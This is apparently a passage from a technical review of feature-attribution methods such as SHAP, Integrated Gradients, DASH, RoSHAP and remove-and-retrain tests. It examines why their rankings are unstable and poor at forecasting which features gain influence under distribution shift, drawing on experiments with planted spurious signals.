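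The opposite case comes from the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, where two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal average attributions (0.94 and 0.90). Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and found a flip rate of 48% for this pair, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Of the 435 feature pairs in these data, 162 had flip rates above 10%. Some of this came from changes in the train–test split, and the count fell to 102 when the data were fixed. With neural networks, the count was 380. Recomputing SHAP for a single fixed network gave only 47 such pairs, so most of the instability came from retraining.

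A survey of 77 public datasets trained 20 models on each, using different seeds and random subsampling during training. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of features correlated above 0.5 had its usual order in the importance ranking reversed in more than 10% of the models. Without subsampling, XGBoost returns the same model for every seed, but new training rows can still change the ranking.

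Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, compares feature rankings with the features that truly drive the outcome. Even mild dependence between features often pushed one of the three main drivers far down the ranking or out of the top ten. This is a different kind of failure, because scores can fail this comparison while describing the model correctly, as model B's would if the outcome truly depended on x₁ alone.

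### The attribution ratios and the Lean proofs

The preprint also estimates how unequal the attributions of two equally useful features become. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors the earlier trees left. Whichever feature the first tree happens to split on removes much of what its near-copy could have explained. The preprint assumes that over T trees the first feature receives T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²), and that attributions are proportional to splits. The ratio of the attributions is then

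φ_first / φ_other = 1/(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.26. Caraker and colleagues measured split-count ratios of 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 at depth three, 1.90 at depth six and 2.49 at depth ten. They explain part of the shortfall by noting that one split captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of a normal variable's variance. Multiplying ρ² by this fraction lowers the prediction to 2.06, close to the 1.99 measured for single-split trees. The correction works less well for deeper trees. At depth six and a correlation of 0.3, the measured ratio was 1.65, while the corrected formula gives 1.06.

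For Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, the preprint gives an infinite ratio at any positive correlation. This result assumes that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which is often false. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients of 1, minimising half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, with unlimited data, gives each feature a coefficient of 1 − λ/1.9 for any λ below 1.9. Lasso therefore keeps both features, with equal weight.

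The trees in a random forest are not trained to correct each other's errors, so neither feature gains a lasting advantage. The preprint argues informally that the ratio is 1 + O(1/√T) for T trees, which approaches 1 as T grows, but it reports no experiment testing this.

Caraker and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. According to the project's page, Lean (2026), a small trusted kernel does the checking, and other programmers have written independent kernels that can expose each other's bugs. A checked proof is therefore very strong evidence that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms as written in Lean, but it is not evidence that the axioms are true of real software or that the accompanying prose describes the formal statements correctly.

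This matters little for the main theorem, which assumes only that two models rank a pair of features differently. The boosting ratio, however, depends on the split-count axioms, and the preprint's own measurements at a correlation of 0.9 fall short of them by a factor of two to four. Lean helped Caraker and colleagues with consistency. Two of their original axioms led to contradictions, which they repaired. They then constructed a toy case with four features and four models that satisfies all the repaired axioms about attribution. This proves that these axioms are consistent, but doesn't show whether XGBoost obeys them. AI agents wrote most of the 305 Lean theorems in a single session, so a human reader still has to compare the formal statements with the prose.

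The preprint does not seem to have a peer-reviewed version, and it contains errors. It says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but SHAP has both properties, and their theorem concerns what users can infer from methods with these properties. Two of the preprint's tables also conflict. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients that differ by 0.2, one table reports a flip rate of 48% and the other reports zero.

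### Averaging and ties

The preprint's remedy, called DASH, is to train many models with different seeds and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. The variance of this average is inversely proportional to the number of models. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that stability rose from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast-cancer data. On the California housing data, where stability was already 0.97, it rose only to 0.98.

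Very similar features need many more models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the pool contained only 50 models, so the zero probably comes from comparing one average with itself. The preprint's formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed.

Averages from a finite number of models are almost never exactly equal, so DASH needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied when their average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. The standard error shrinks as models are added, so a pair tied at 25 models may no longer be tied at 200. A tie means that the available models are not enough to rank the two features, which doesn't prove that they are interchangeable.

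In the sensor example, an equal mix of models A and B gives each sensor an average influence of 0.40. This average fairly summarizes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a developer usually deploys one model. If the second sensor fails, her error will triple if she deployed B and stay the same if she deployed A, yet the average is 0.40 either way. Marginal SHAP on the deployed model shows which sensor it uses, so the supposedly unstable ranking is the better guide here. The preprint itself recommends reporting the single model's scores alongside the average for debugging a deployed model.

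DASH scores can also be inaccurate when the average of all the models' predictions is deployed, because DASH averages absolute values. Two models with sensor weights of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) have training errors of only 1.05, and their average prediction is the same as model C's. Each sensor's influence in C is 0.40, but DASH gives each a score of 1.20.

### RoSHAP and reports of a range

RoSHAP ranks features by how their scores vary over repeated fits. Xiang and colleagues draw many random samples from the data with replacement, refit the model on each, and add up the absolute SHAP values of each feature on the cases left out. The score is

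RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals and s is the standard deviation of all of them. A feature scores high if the model uses it often, heavily and consistently.

They simulated 600 cases with 1,000 features, ten of which carried information about the label. RoSHAP placed eight of the ten in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or ten. They report four for a single SHAP run, although their table shows a fifth in twelfth place. The single run gave no weight to the strongest feature. Repeated fitting clearly helps separate signal from noise here, but the simulated features were independent within each class, so none was a near-copy of another.

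The formula gives near-copies low scores. Suppose half the refits yield model A and half yield model B. Each sensor then has an influence of 0.80 in half the refits and zero in the rest, so P₀ = 0.5, m = 0.80 and s = 0.40, and its score is 0.80. A third feature with the same average influence of 0.40 but a standard deviation of only 0.04 scores 4.0. RoSHAP ranks the sensors lower because their influence varies across refits, but that variation is a reason to worry about what happens if one sensor fails.

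Xiang and colleagues also use the scores to select a small set of features and refit the model on only those. They test the refitted model on held-out cases from the same data, where dropping one of two nearly identical features barely affects performance. After the shift, a model that kept only the second sensor would have no other source for the signal.

One can also report how much a feature's importance varies within the Rashomon set. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a method by Fisher and colleagues that computes a feature's importance in every model of the set and reports the range. Later methods, such as the Rashomon Importance Distribution, give the whole distribution. The range or distribution is more useful than an average for someone worried about a shift, because a wide range shows that the training data do not determine how much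 a model relies on the feature.

The range depends heavily on the tolerance ε. Suppose the sensor weights add up to 1. If we allow a training error 0.005 above that of model C, the weight on x₂ can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the error after the sensor fails lies between 1.01 and 3.01. If we allow 0.05, the weight can lie between −1.08 and 2.08, and the error can reach 9.72. These calculations assume that the second sensor fails, which the training data give no reason to expect. More data from the training distribution would not help to choose between models A and B, because their expected errors there are identical. A few labelled cases in which the two sensors clearly disagree could separate them.

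## How attributions are validated, and why masking complicates the tests

Except in experiments with planted features, researchers don't know in advance which features a trained network relies on, so they can't compare its attributions with a correct answer. Most validation tests instead check for consequences that correct attributions should have. A method can pass all of these tests on data like the training data and still fail to identify a feature whose influence will grow when the distribution shifts.

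### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the experimenter replaces the features of an input with an uninformative value, starting with the highest attribution, and records how quickly the output falls. In an insertion test, she starts from an uninformative input and restores the features in the same order. Researchers who work on text often use two related scores, where f is the model's confidence in its original prediction:

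sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top features kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the top features removed)

A good ranking has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

How methods rank can depend on how the experimenter treats negative attributions. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested several methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a standard image network. They scored each method by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so higher is better. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, SmoothGrad scored 0.165 and IG 0.080. When they counted only positive attributions, SmoothGrad fell to 0.020, while IG changed little, to 0.076.

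Passing a deletion test shows that replacing the highly ranked features changes the output on the data tested. In the linear example f = x₁ + 5x₂, replacing x₁ with its training mean changes the output by 0.80 on average, and replacing x₂ with its mean changes it by 0.08. These averages equal the features' SHAP influences. SHAP therefore passes a deletion test on the training data, but after the shift x₂ has five times the influence of x₁.

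### Inputs the model has never seen

If a model's output changes when half the pixels in a photograph are replaced with grey, the cause may be the lost information or the fact that the altered photograph is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

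Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is incomplete. They point out that, for one fixed model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the features. But the model never learned from data how to respond to the replacement. Suppose a developer trains BERT, a language model, to judge the sentiment of single words, and then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in that training, so the output for it depends largely on the network's starting weights and settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, but this one partly reflects arbitrary details of the training setup.

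To see how much the choice of replacement matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two text datasets and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They compared five ways of removing a word: hiding it from the network's attention, substituting a mask symbol, deleting it from the sequence, setting its internal representation to zero, and averaging the predictions over plausible words proposed by a language model. Because each method removed the same words, they took differences in accuracy as a sign of how strange the altered text was to the classifier. Accuracy was highest with hiding the word and using the mask symbol. On film reviews, zeroing gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than the mask symbol did.

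Averaging over plausible words, a form of conditional replacement, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it seems the most principled remedy because the altered inputs look realistic. With a perfect language model and a well-calibrated classifier, the averaged prediction would be the best possible one from the remaining words, so the result probably reflects how badly BERT fills in many gaps at once. Conditional replacement therefore requires a good second model, and it took too much computation for Hase and colleagues to include in their training experiments. Like conditional SHAP, it can also assign importance to features that the model doesn't use.

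Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a masked copy of every example to the training data, so that masked text is no longer outside the training distribution. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked text. It also changed the results of the validation tests. The table gives the scores on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, in percentage points of confidence. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score.

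| Method | Sufficiency, standard training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, standard training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| IG | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency with standard training but lost to it with counterfactual training, so the ranking of explanation methods can depend on whether the model was trained on masked inputs. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets, but it optimizes the score directly, so its success is weak evidence that it found the words the model normally uses.

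### Missingness bias

Masking can also push predictions in a consistent direction, an effect known as missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a network that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour remains visible. A method such as SHAP or LIME would then credit the irrelevant parts with helping to detect the tumour.

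They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

bias = D_KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on clean inputs)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal. If a model predicts "tumour" for half of the clean scans but only 10% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. A low bias does not guarantee sensible predictions, because a model that guessed at random on masked scans would also predict "tumour" half the time and have a bias of zero.

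Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and transforms its logits, the raw class scores z, into Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and vector b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the clean input. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. They report that, across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the network's architecture. On the brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values sometimes made the bias worse.

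MCal takes little compute, but it needs access to the logits and a sample of masked inputs. It can overfit when there are many classes, since W and b contain about a million numbers for 1,000 classes. The fitting target is also questionable for individual cases. If the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction, but the correction is fitted to predict "tumour". The resulting attributions describe the corrected model, so they apply to the system in use only if it includes the correction.

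Sridhar and colleagues also note that people can deliberately build models that make explanations based on masking misleading.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
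3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attributions.

They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information. Without retraining, removing features in the order of even the worst possible ranking quickly reduced accuracy, so the ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing those four features, as it should for a ranking that puts them last.

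On three image datasets, the gradient, IG and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals) all did worse than a random ranking of pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat the random ranking. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those attributions, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on small images, where accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by IG or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) were gone.

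Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose attributions they are testing. This matters in the two-sensor example, where model B uses only the second sensor and marginal SHAP correctly ranks that sensor first. If we remove that sensor and retrain, the new model uses the first sensor and has the same error of 1.01. Under ROAR, SHAP's ranking would count as a failure, although the deployed model's error triples when the second sensor breaks. Results after retraining are more relevant to a developer who plans to retrain once a feature disappears.

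DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a related test by Salih and colleagues (2022), who remove the top features, retrain the model, and compare the rankings of the remaining features. In the example, the first sensor would jump from zero influence to the top. Under this test, such a jump counts as a weakness of the attribution method, but here the SHAP values are correct for both the original and retrained models. The jump is better understood as a sign that the data contain a substitute for the removed feature.

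Retraining introduces other problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can help the new network recognize the image. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR favours blurry attributions. They removed half of each picture in a bird dataset without using any model to choose the pixels. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Blurring an attribution map makes the removed areas more like rectangles, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons even though it cannot add information about the model.

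They also prove that a map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that identifies the model perfectly. Suppose the label equals the first of two random binary features, and a model uses either the first or the second. If a map correctly points to the second feature, the experimenter removes that feature, and the retrained network can still predict the label from the first. A map that always points to the first feature, whichever feature the model uses, gets a perfect score.

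Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, explain IG's poor results by the signs of the attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so those with large negative scores remain, and these often show part of the object. A pixel can receive a negative score even when it supports the correct class. Suppose three classes start with equal logits, and a pixel raises the first by 1 and the second by 2. The probability of the first class falls from 0.33 to 0.24, so the pixel receives a negative attribution for that class. A retrained network can still use the pixel to recognize the first class. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since IG and the gradient slightly outperformed random rankings when the scores were squared.

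Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest. To save time, they adjust only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training images, which they report is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Adjusting only the final layer also keeps the tested model closer to the original, though the two still differ.

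They then score each method by the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing them. On ImageNet, IG scored 21.5 with ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with the Swin transformer, a network of a different design, where its curves nearly matched those of a random ranking. A smoothed version of IG scored about 30 on both. Validating IG on one network is therefore weak evidence that it works on another. Cai and colleagues cite IG's high scores in their smaller experiments as evidence that the new test is sound, because theory predicts that IG should do well. This reasoning is somewhat circular if the test is then used to evaluate IG.

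One of their explanations for the Swin result is that contributions can cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG gives both features zero. They suggest averaging over several paths, but in this example an average that treats the features alike would still give each feature zero, because the two attributions would be equal and must sum to zero. The Shapley values are also zero. Yet if a shift separates the two features, for instance at (1, 3), the output rises to 4.

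### Masks inside SHAP and IG

The attribution methods also evaluate the model on strange inputs, so better test procedures solve only part of the problem. In the sensor example, marginal SHAP evaluates the model on pairs of readings that disagree by far more than any pair in the training data. IG with a black baseline evaluates an image network on darkened versions of the photograph.

Murphy and Shrestha show how this can distort IG. They took a function of two variables with a small bump and moved the bump around a circle, while measuring the attribution at a fixed point away from it. IG changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point, even though the function near the point had not changed. On photographs, IG accumulated most of its attribution early on the path, far from the image itself.

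Their alternative, Reveal-IG, replaces the line of single inputs with a sequence of probability distributions. It begins with a broad distribution, which contains almost no information about the case, and gradually narrows it around the input x. If θ stands for the parameters of the distribution q_θ, the method follows the expected output

G(θ) = E[f(z)], where z is drawn from q_θ

and assigns feature j the part of the change in G that comes from its own parameters:

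aⱼ = ∫ (∂G/∂θⱼ) · dθⱼ

For images, Reveal-IG starts each pixel as random noise and ends with its actual value plus a little noise. For tables, it starts with each feature's full range of training values and gradually gives more weight to values near the observed one. The bump still affected Reveal-IG, but less. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 in the insertion and deletion test based on positive attributions, compared with 0.104 for the next-best method. Results on three tabular datasets were mixed, and KernelSHAP often matched or beat Reveal-IG on the deletion-type measures.

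The extra sampling makes Reveal-IG about seven times slower than IG on images, at 1.1 seconds per explanation. On the bike-rental table it took 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG and KernelSHAP. The attributions add up to a change in expected output, and the expected output under the final distribution differs slightly from the model's output for the case. Murphy and Shrestha also draw the features independently, so combinations that never occur in the data remain a problem.

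Reveal-IG has the same limitation as marginal SHAP when used to forecast a shift. Its tabular version recombines feature values from the training set, so it never evaluates the model outside the training range. It would miss the term 5·max(0, x₂ − 1) if no training value of x₂ exceeded 1.

These remedies aim to explain decisions about familiar data, where a model's reaction to strange inputs is a nuisance. But forecasting the effects of a shift requires knowing how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs like those the shift will bring. A model's reaction to black rectangles is a poor guide to how it will handle images from a new scanner, and making the masks look more like the training data does not help.

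### Randomized weights, agreement and stability

Some tests do not require masking the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the attributions before and after. Attributions that barely change cannot explain what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its attributions with those of a normally trained network.

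The gradient passed the weight-randomization test, while guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture whatever the weights. For IG, the rank correlation between the original and new attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when the attributions were compared by absolute value. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Much of this is due to the factor (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) in the formula, which gives black pixels zero attribution in any network when the baseline is black. A feature's influence is a mean of absolute attributions, so for images it is based on the version of IG that responds less to the weights.

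Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed the randomization test on this task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), sensitivity to the weights is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. For example, SHAP could easily pass on a network that contains the term 5·max(0, x₂ − 1), because randomizing the weights would change its scores, and still give x₂ almost no attribution on the training data.

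Agreement between methods is even weaker evidence. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between KernelSHAP and LIME on patches of images, but 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad on single pixels. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes such differences mainly to methods measuring different effects. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output with the same baseline and value function before treating their disagreement as a fault. Even after that check, agreement measures quality only when the correct ranking is known, according to *Order in the Court* (2021). In the linear example, SHAP and IG agree perfectly, both giving x₂ a tenth of the influence of x₁ in training, but neither indicates the coming reversal.

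A final group of tests checks whether attributions stay similar when the input changes slightly. Murphy and Shrestha moved each tabular input 0.1 standard deviations in each of 50 random directions and recorded the largest normalized change in the attributions. On the bike-rental data, KernelSHAP scored 4.1 and IG 6.4, where lower is more stable. LIME was the most stable of the eight methods, at 2.0, but had the worst result on each of the other three measures. Stability is useful if someone has to act on an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. The changes tested are also tiny compared with a shift that spreads a feature to fifty times its usual range.

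### A direct test of prospective use

Researchers could test prospective use with existing data, by training a model on the early years of a dated dataset and treating the later years as the future. A convincing test would need at least the following:

- **A fixed ranking.** Researchers compute it from the early data alone and specify the method, the background and the scoring rule before looking at the later data.
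- **A measured change.** They keep the model fixed and subtract each feature's influence on the early data from its influence on the later data, against the same background. Absolute growth is a better measure than percentage growth, since a negligible feature can grow a hundredfold and remain negligible.
- **Simple comparison rankings.** These should include a random order, the features' past instability, and past instability multiplied by the model's measured sensitivity to each feature.

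Attributions need to predict growth in a feature's influence, not just its later level. In a mild shift, most features keep roughly the same influence, so a ranking by training scores will correlate well with later scores even if it misses every feature whose influence grew.

The test should also cover many shifts, including periods when little changed. With 20 features, a random shortlist of three has a 40% chance of including at least one of the three that grow most. One success would therefore prove little, but random shortlists would succeed in five independent shifts in a row only about 1% of the time. Since SHAP values computed after a shift also rely on masked inputs, the results would be more convincing if they held for more than one background.

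A search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no study that ran such a test, but it did not cover older papers or work published elsewhere. The closest results all explain a shift after it has happened. *ShapShift* (2026) divides the change in a model's average prediction among interpretable differences between the old and new data. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) matches new cases with old ones and simulates the shift a few features at a time. Mougan Navarro compares the distributions of SHAP values before and after the shift.

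## Experiments with planted features

Researchers can create the missing ground truth by choosing in advance which feature a model will rely on. They plant a signal in the training data, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray from one class, and train a network on that data. They then confirm that the network uses the signal, usually by adding it to other images and counting how many predictions change. Finally, they compute attributions and check whether these reveal the signal.

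The experiment needs a second network that does not rely on the tag. If attributions highlight the tag in both networks, they don't help a user tell which one is defective. The choice of images also matters, because a developer hoping to anticipate the problem may only have images without the tag. Someone inspecting images with the tag already has the data in which it matters.

Most planted signals already have a large influence in training, so the experiments mainly test whether attribution reveals an existing dependence that could cause errors after a shift. They provide less evidence about features whose influence starts small and grows.

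### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network reached 97% accuracy on test pictures of the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use the background.

They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that puts all the importance on the background. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. IG scored highest, at 0.70, and KernelSHAP scored 0.58. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, scored below 0.08, probably because they concentrate importance on a few pixels, whereas the mask spreads it evenly.

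A second mask weighted the background by the method's own attribution for the same background without an animal. With this mask every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad rose from 0.075 with the first mask to 0.98. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the background, but the second comparison is lenient because each method's own attributions help define the mask it is scored against.

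Attribution was less useful for finding mislabelled training examples. For the mislabelled images, maps from a network trained with 10% of the labels flipped had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99 with maps from a network trained on the correct labels.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with IG. For a model that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3, so the median with IG was the same for both models. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected models with other defects more firmly, and mainly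 because the predicted labels were wrong.

The out-of-distribution test used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues computed attributions for these pictures with a network trained on clothing and with three others, trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. For IG, the maps from the other three networks had an SSIM of 0.67 to 0.70 with the map from the clothing network, but the rank correlations between the same maps were all within 0.003 of zero. KernelSHAP's maps looked less consistently alike, with SSIMs from 0.38 to 0.72, and their rankings were also nearly uncorrelated.

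A user could see a plausible outline of a shoe in such a map and not realize that the network had never been trained on shoes. The rankings do differ, but the user would need a second network trained on the new data to notice. The test also varies the model and keeps the input fixed, whereas influence growth concerns a fixed model that receives new inputs. The test therefore shows that attribution maps are a poor way to detect unfamiliar data, but it leaves open whether they can identify the features responsible.

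### When nobody mentions the tag

Developers rarely know which spurious feature to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this case with hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled for arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of a single class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. The models were a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50.

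To confirm reliance, they took images that the network did not assign to the chosen class j, added the signal, and measured

spurious score = P(prediction becomes j after the signal is added)

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They tested four attribution methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and guided backpropagation) but not SHAP. For images that contain the tag, the table gives the SSIM between each method's map and a mask covering only the tag. The first number in each cell is for the network that relies on the tag, and the second is for the normal network.

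| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

All four methods find the tag when the network relies on it, but most find it nearly as well when the network doesn't use it. On dog breeds, the gradient's map matches the tag better for the normal network than for the one that relies on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. No method reliably reveals the blurred background.

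To test whether the maps could reveal a signal the user doesn't know about, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on images without the tag. High similarity would mean that these maps could not alert a user to the tag. IG scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale, and guided backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75. They conclude that the methods give no sign of an unknown tag.

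That conclusion is plausible, but low similarity scores are odd evidence for it because they mean the maps did differ. Two normal networks trained with different seeds might also produce maps that differ just as much, but that comparison is missing. And a developer with only one model would have no normal network to compare it with, so they would have to recognize from a single unfamiliar-looking map that something was wrong.

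The user study gives more direct evidence. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept the user chooses affects the output, or from influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. The table shows the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

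| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Relying model, not told | Normal model, told | Relying model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people a little more cautious about the defective model, but their median rating of 3 was neutral. The only group that rejected the model had been told about the signals and used TCAV, which requires the user to name the concept in advance.

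Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to confirm a suspected signal by computing attributions on inputs that contain it, for the class it goes with. However, anyone who can add the signal to an image can also compute the spurious score, which directly measures the signal's effect on the predictions. This seems preferable, especially as SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing on Bilodeau and colleagues' version of the task.

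### Salience and usefulness

The watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues helps explain why maps highlight a tag that the network ignores. It started from a well-known success in 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a network that distinguished horses from cars. LRP, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Many people took this as proof that attribution can expose such shortcuts.

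Clark and colleagues considered four reasons why a watermark might receive a high attribution. It might be informative about the class, act as a suppressor that helps the network subtract the watermark from the picture underneath, be new to the network, or stand out visually. The first two explanations imply clear differences between networks trained with misleading watermarks, with evenly spread ones and with none. Novelty should produce a high attribution only in the network trained without watermarks, while visual salience should produce one in all three.

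All three did, with other methods as well as IG. Across the five methods tested, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance. Two controls that don't use the network gave similar figures, 39% for an edge-detection filter and 51% for the raw pixel values.

The network trained without watermarks gave them the highest importance of any network. For IG, the choice between training without watermarks and training with evenly spread ones explained 13% of the variation. Yet this network's AUROC fell only from 0.90 on clean test images to 0.87 on those with evenly spread watermarks, a much smaller drop than the misled network's.

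In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues planted a signal in the brightness of the whole image. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and in the misleading version of the data they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUROC of a network trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer associated with the class. They then measured what share of the importance went to the lightness channel, as opposed to hue and saturation. For every method except deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, the share rose with the brightness of the test image regardless of the training set. Deconvolution was more useful because it responded to changed brightness only in the network that had learned to use brightness.

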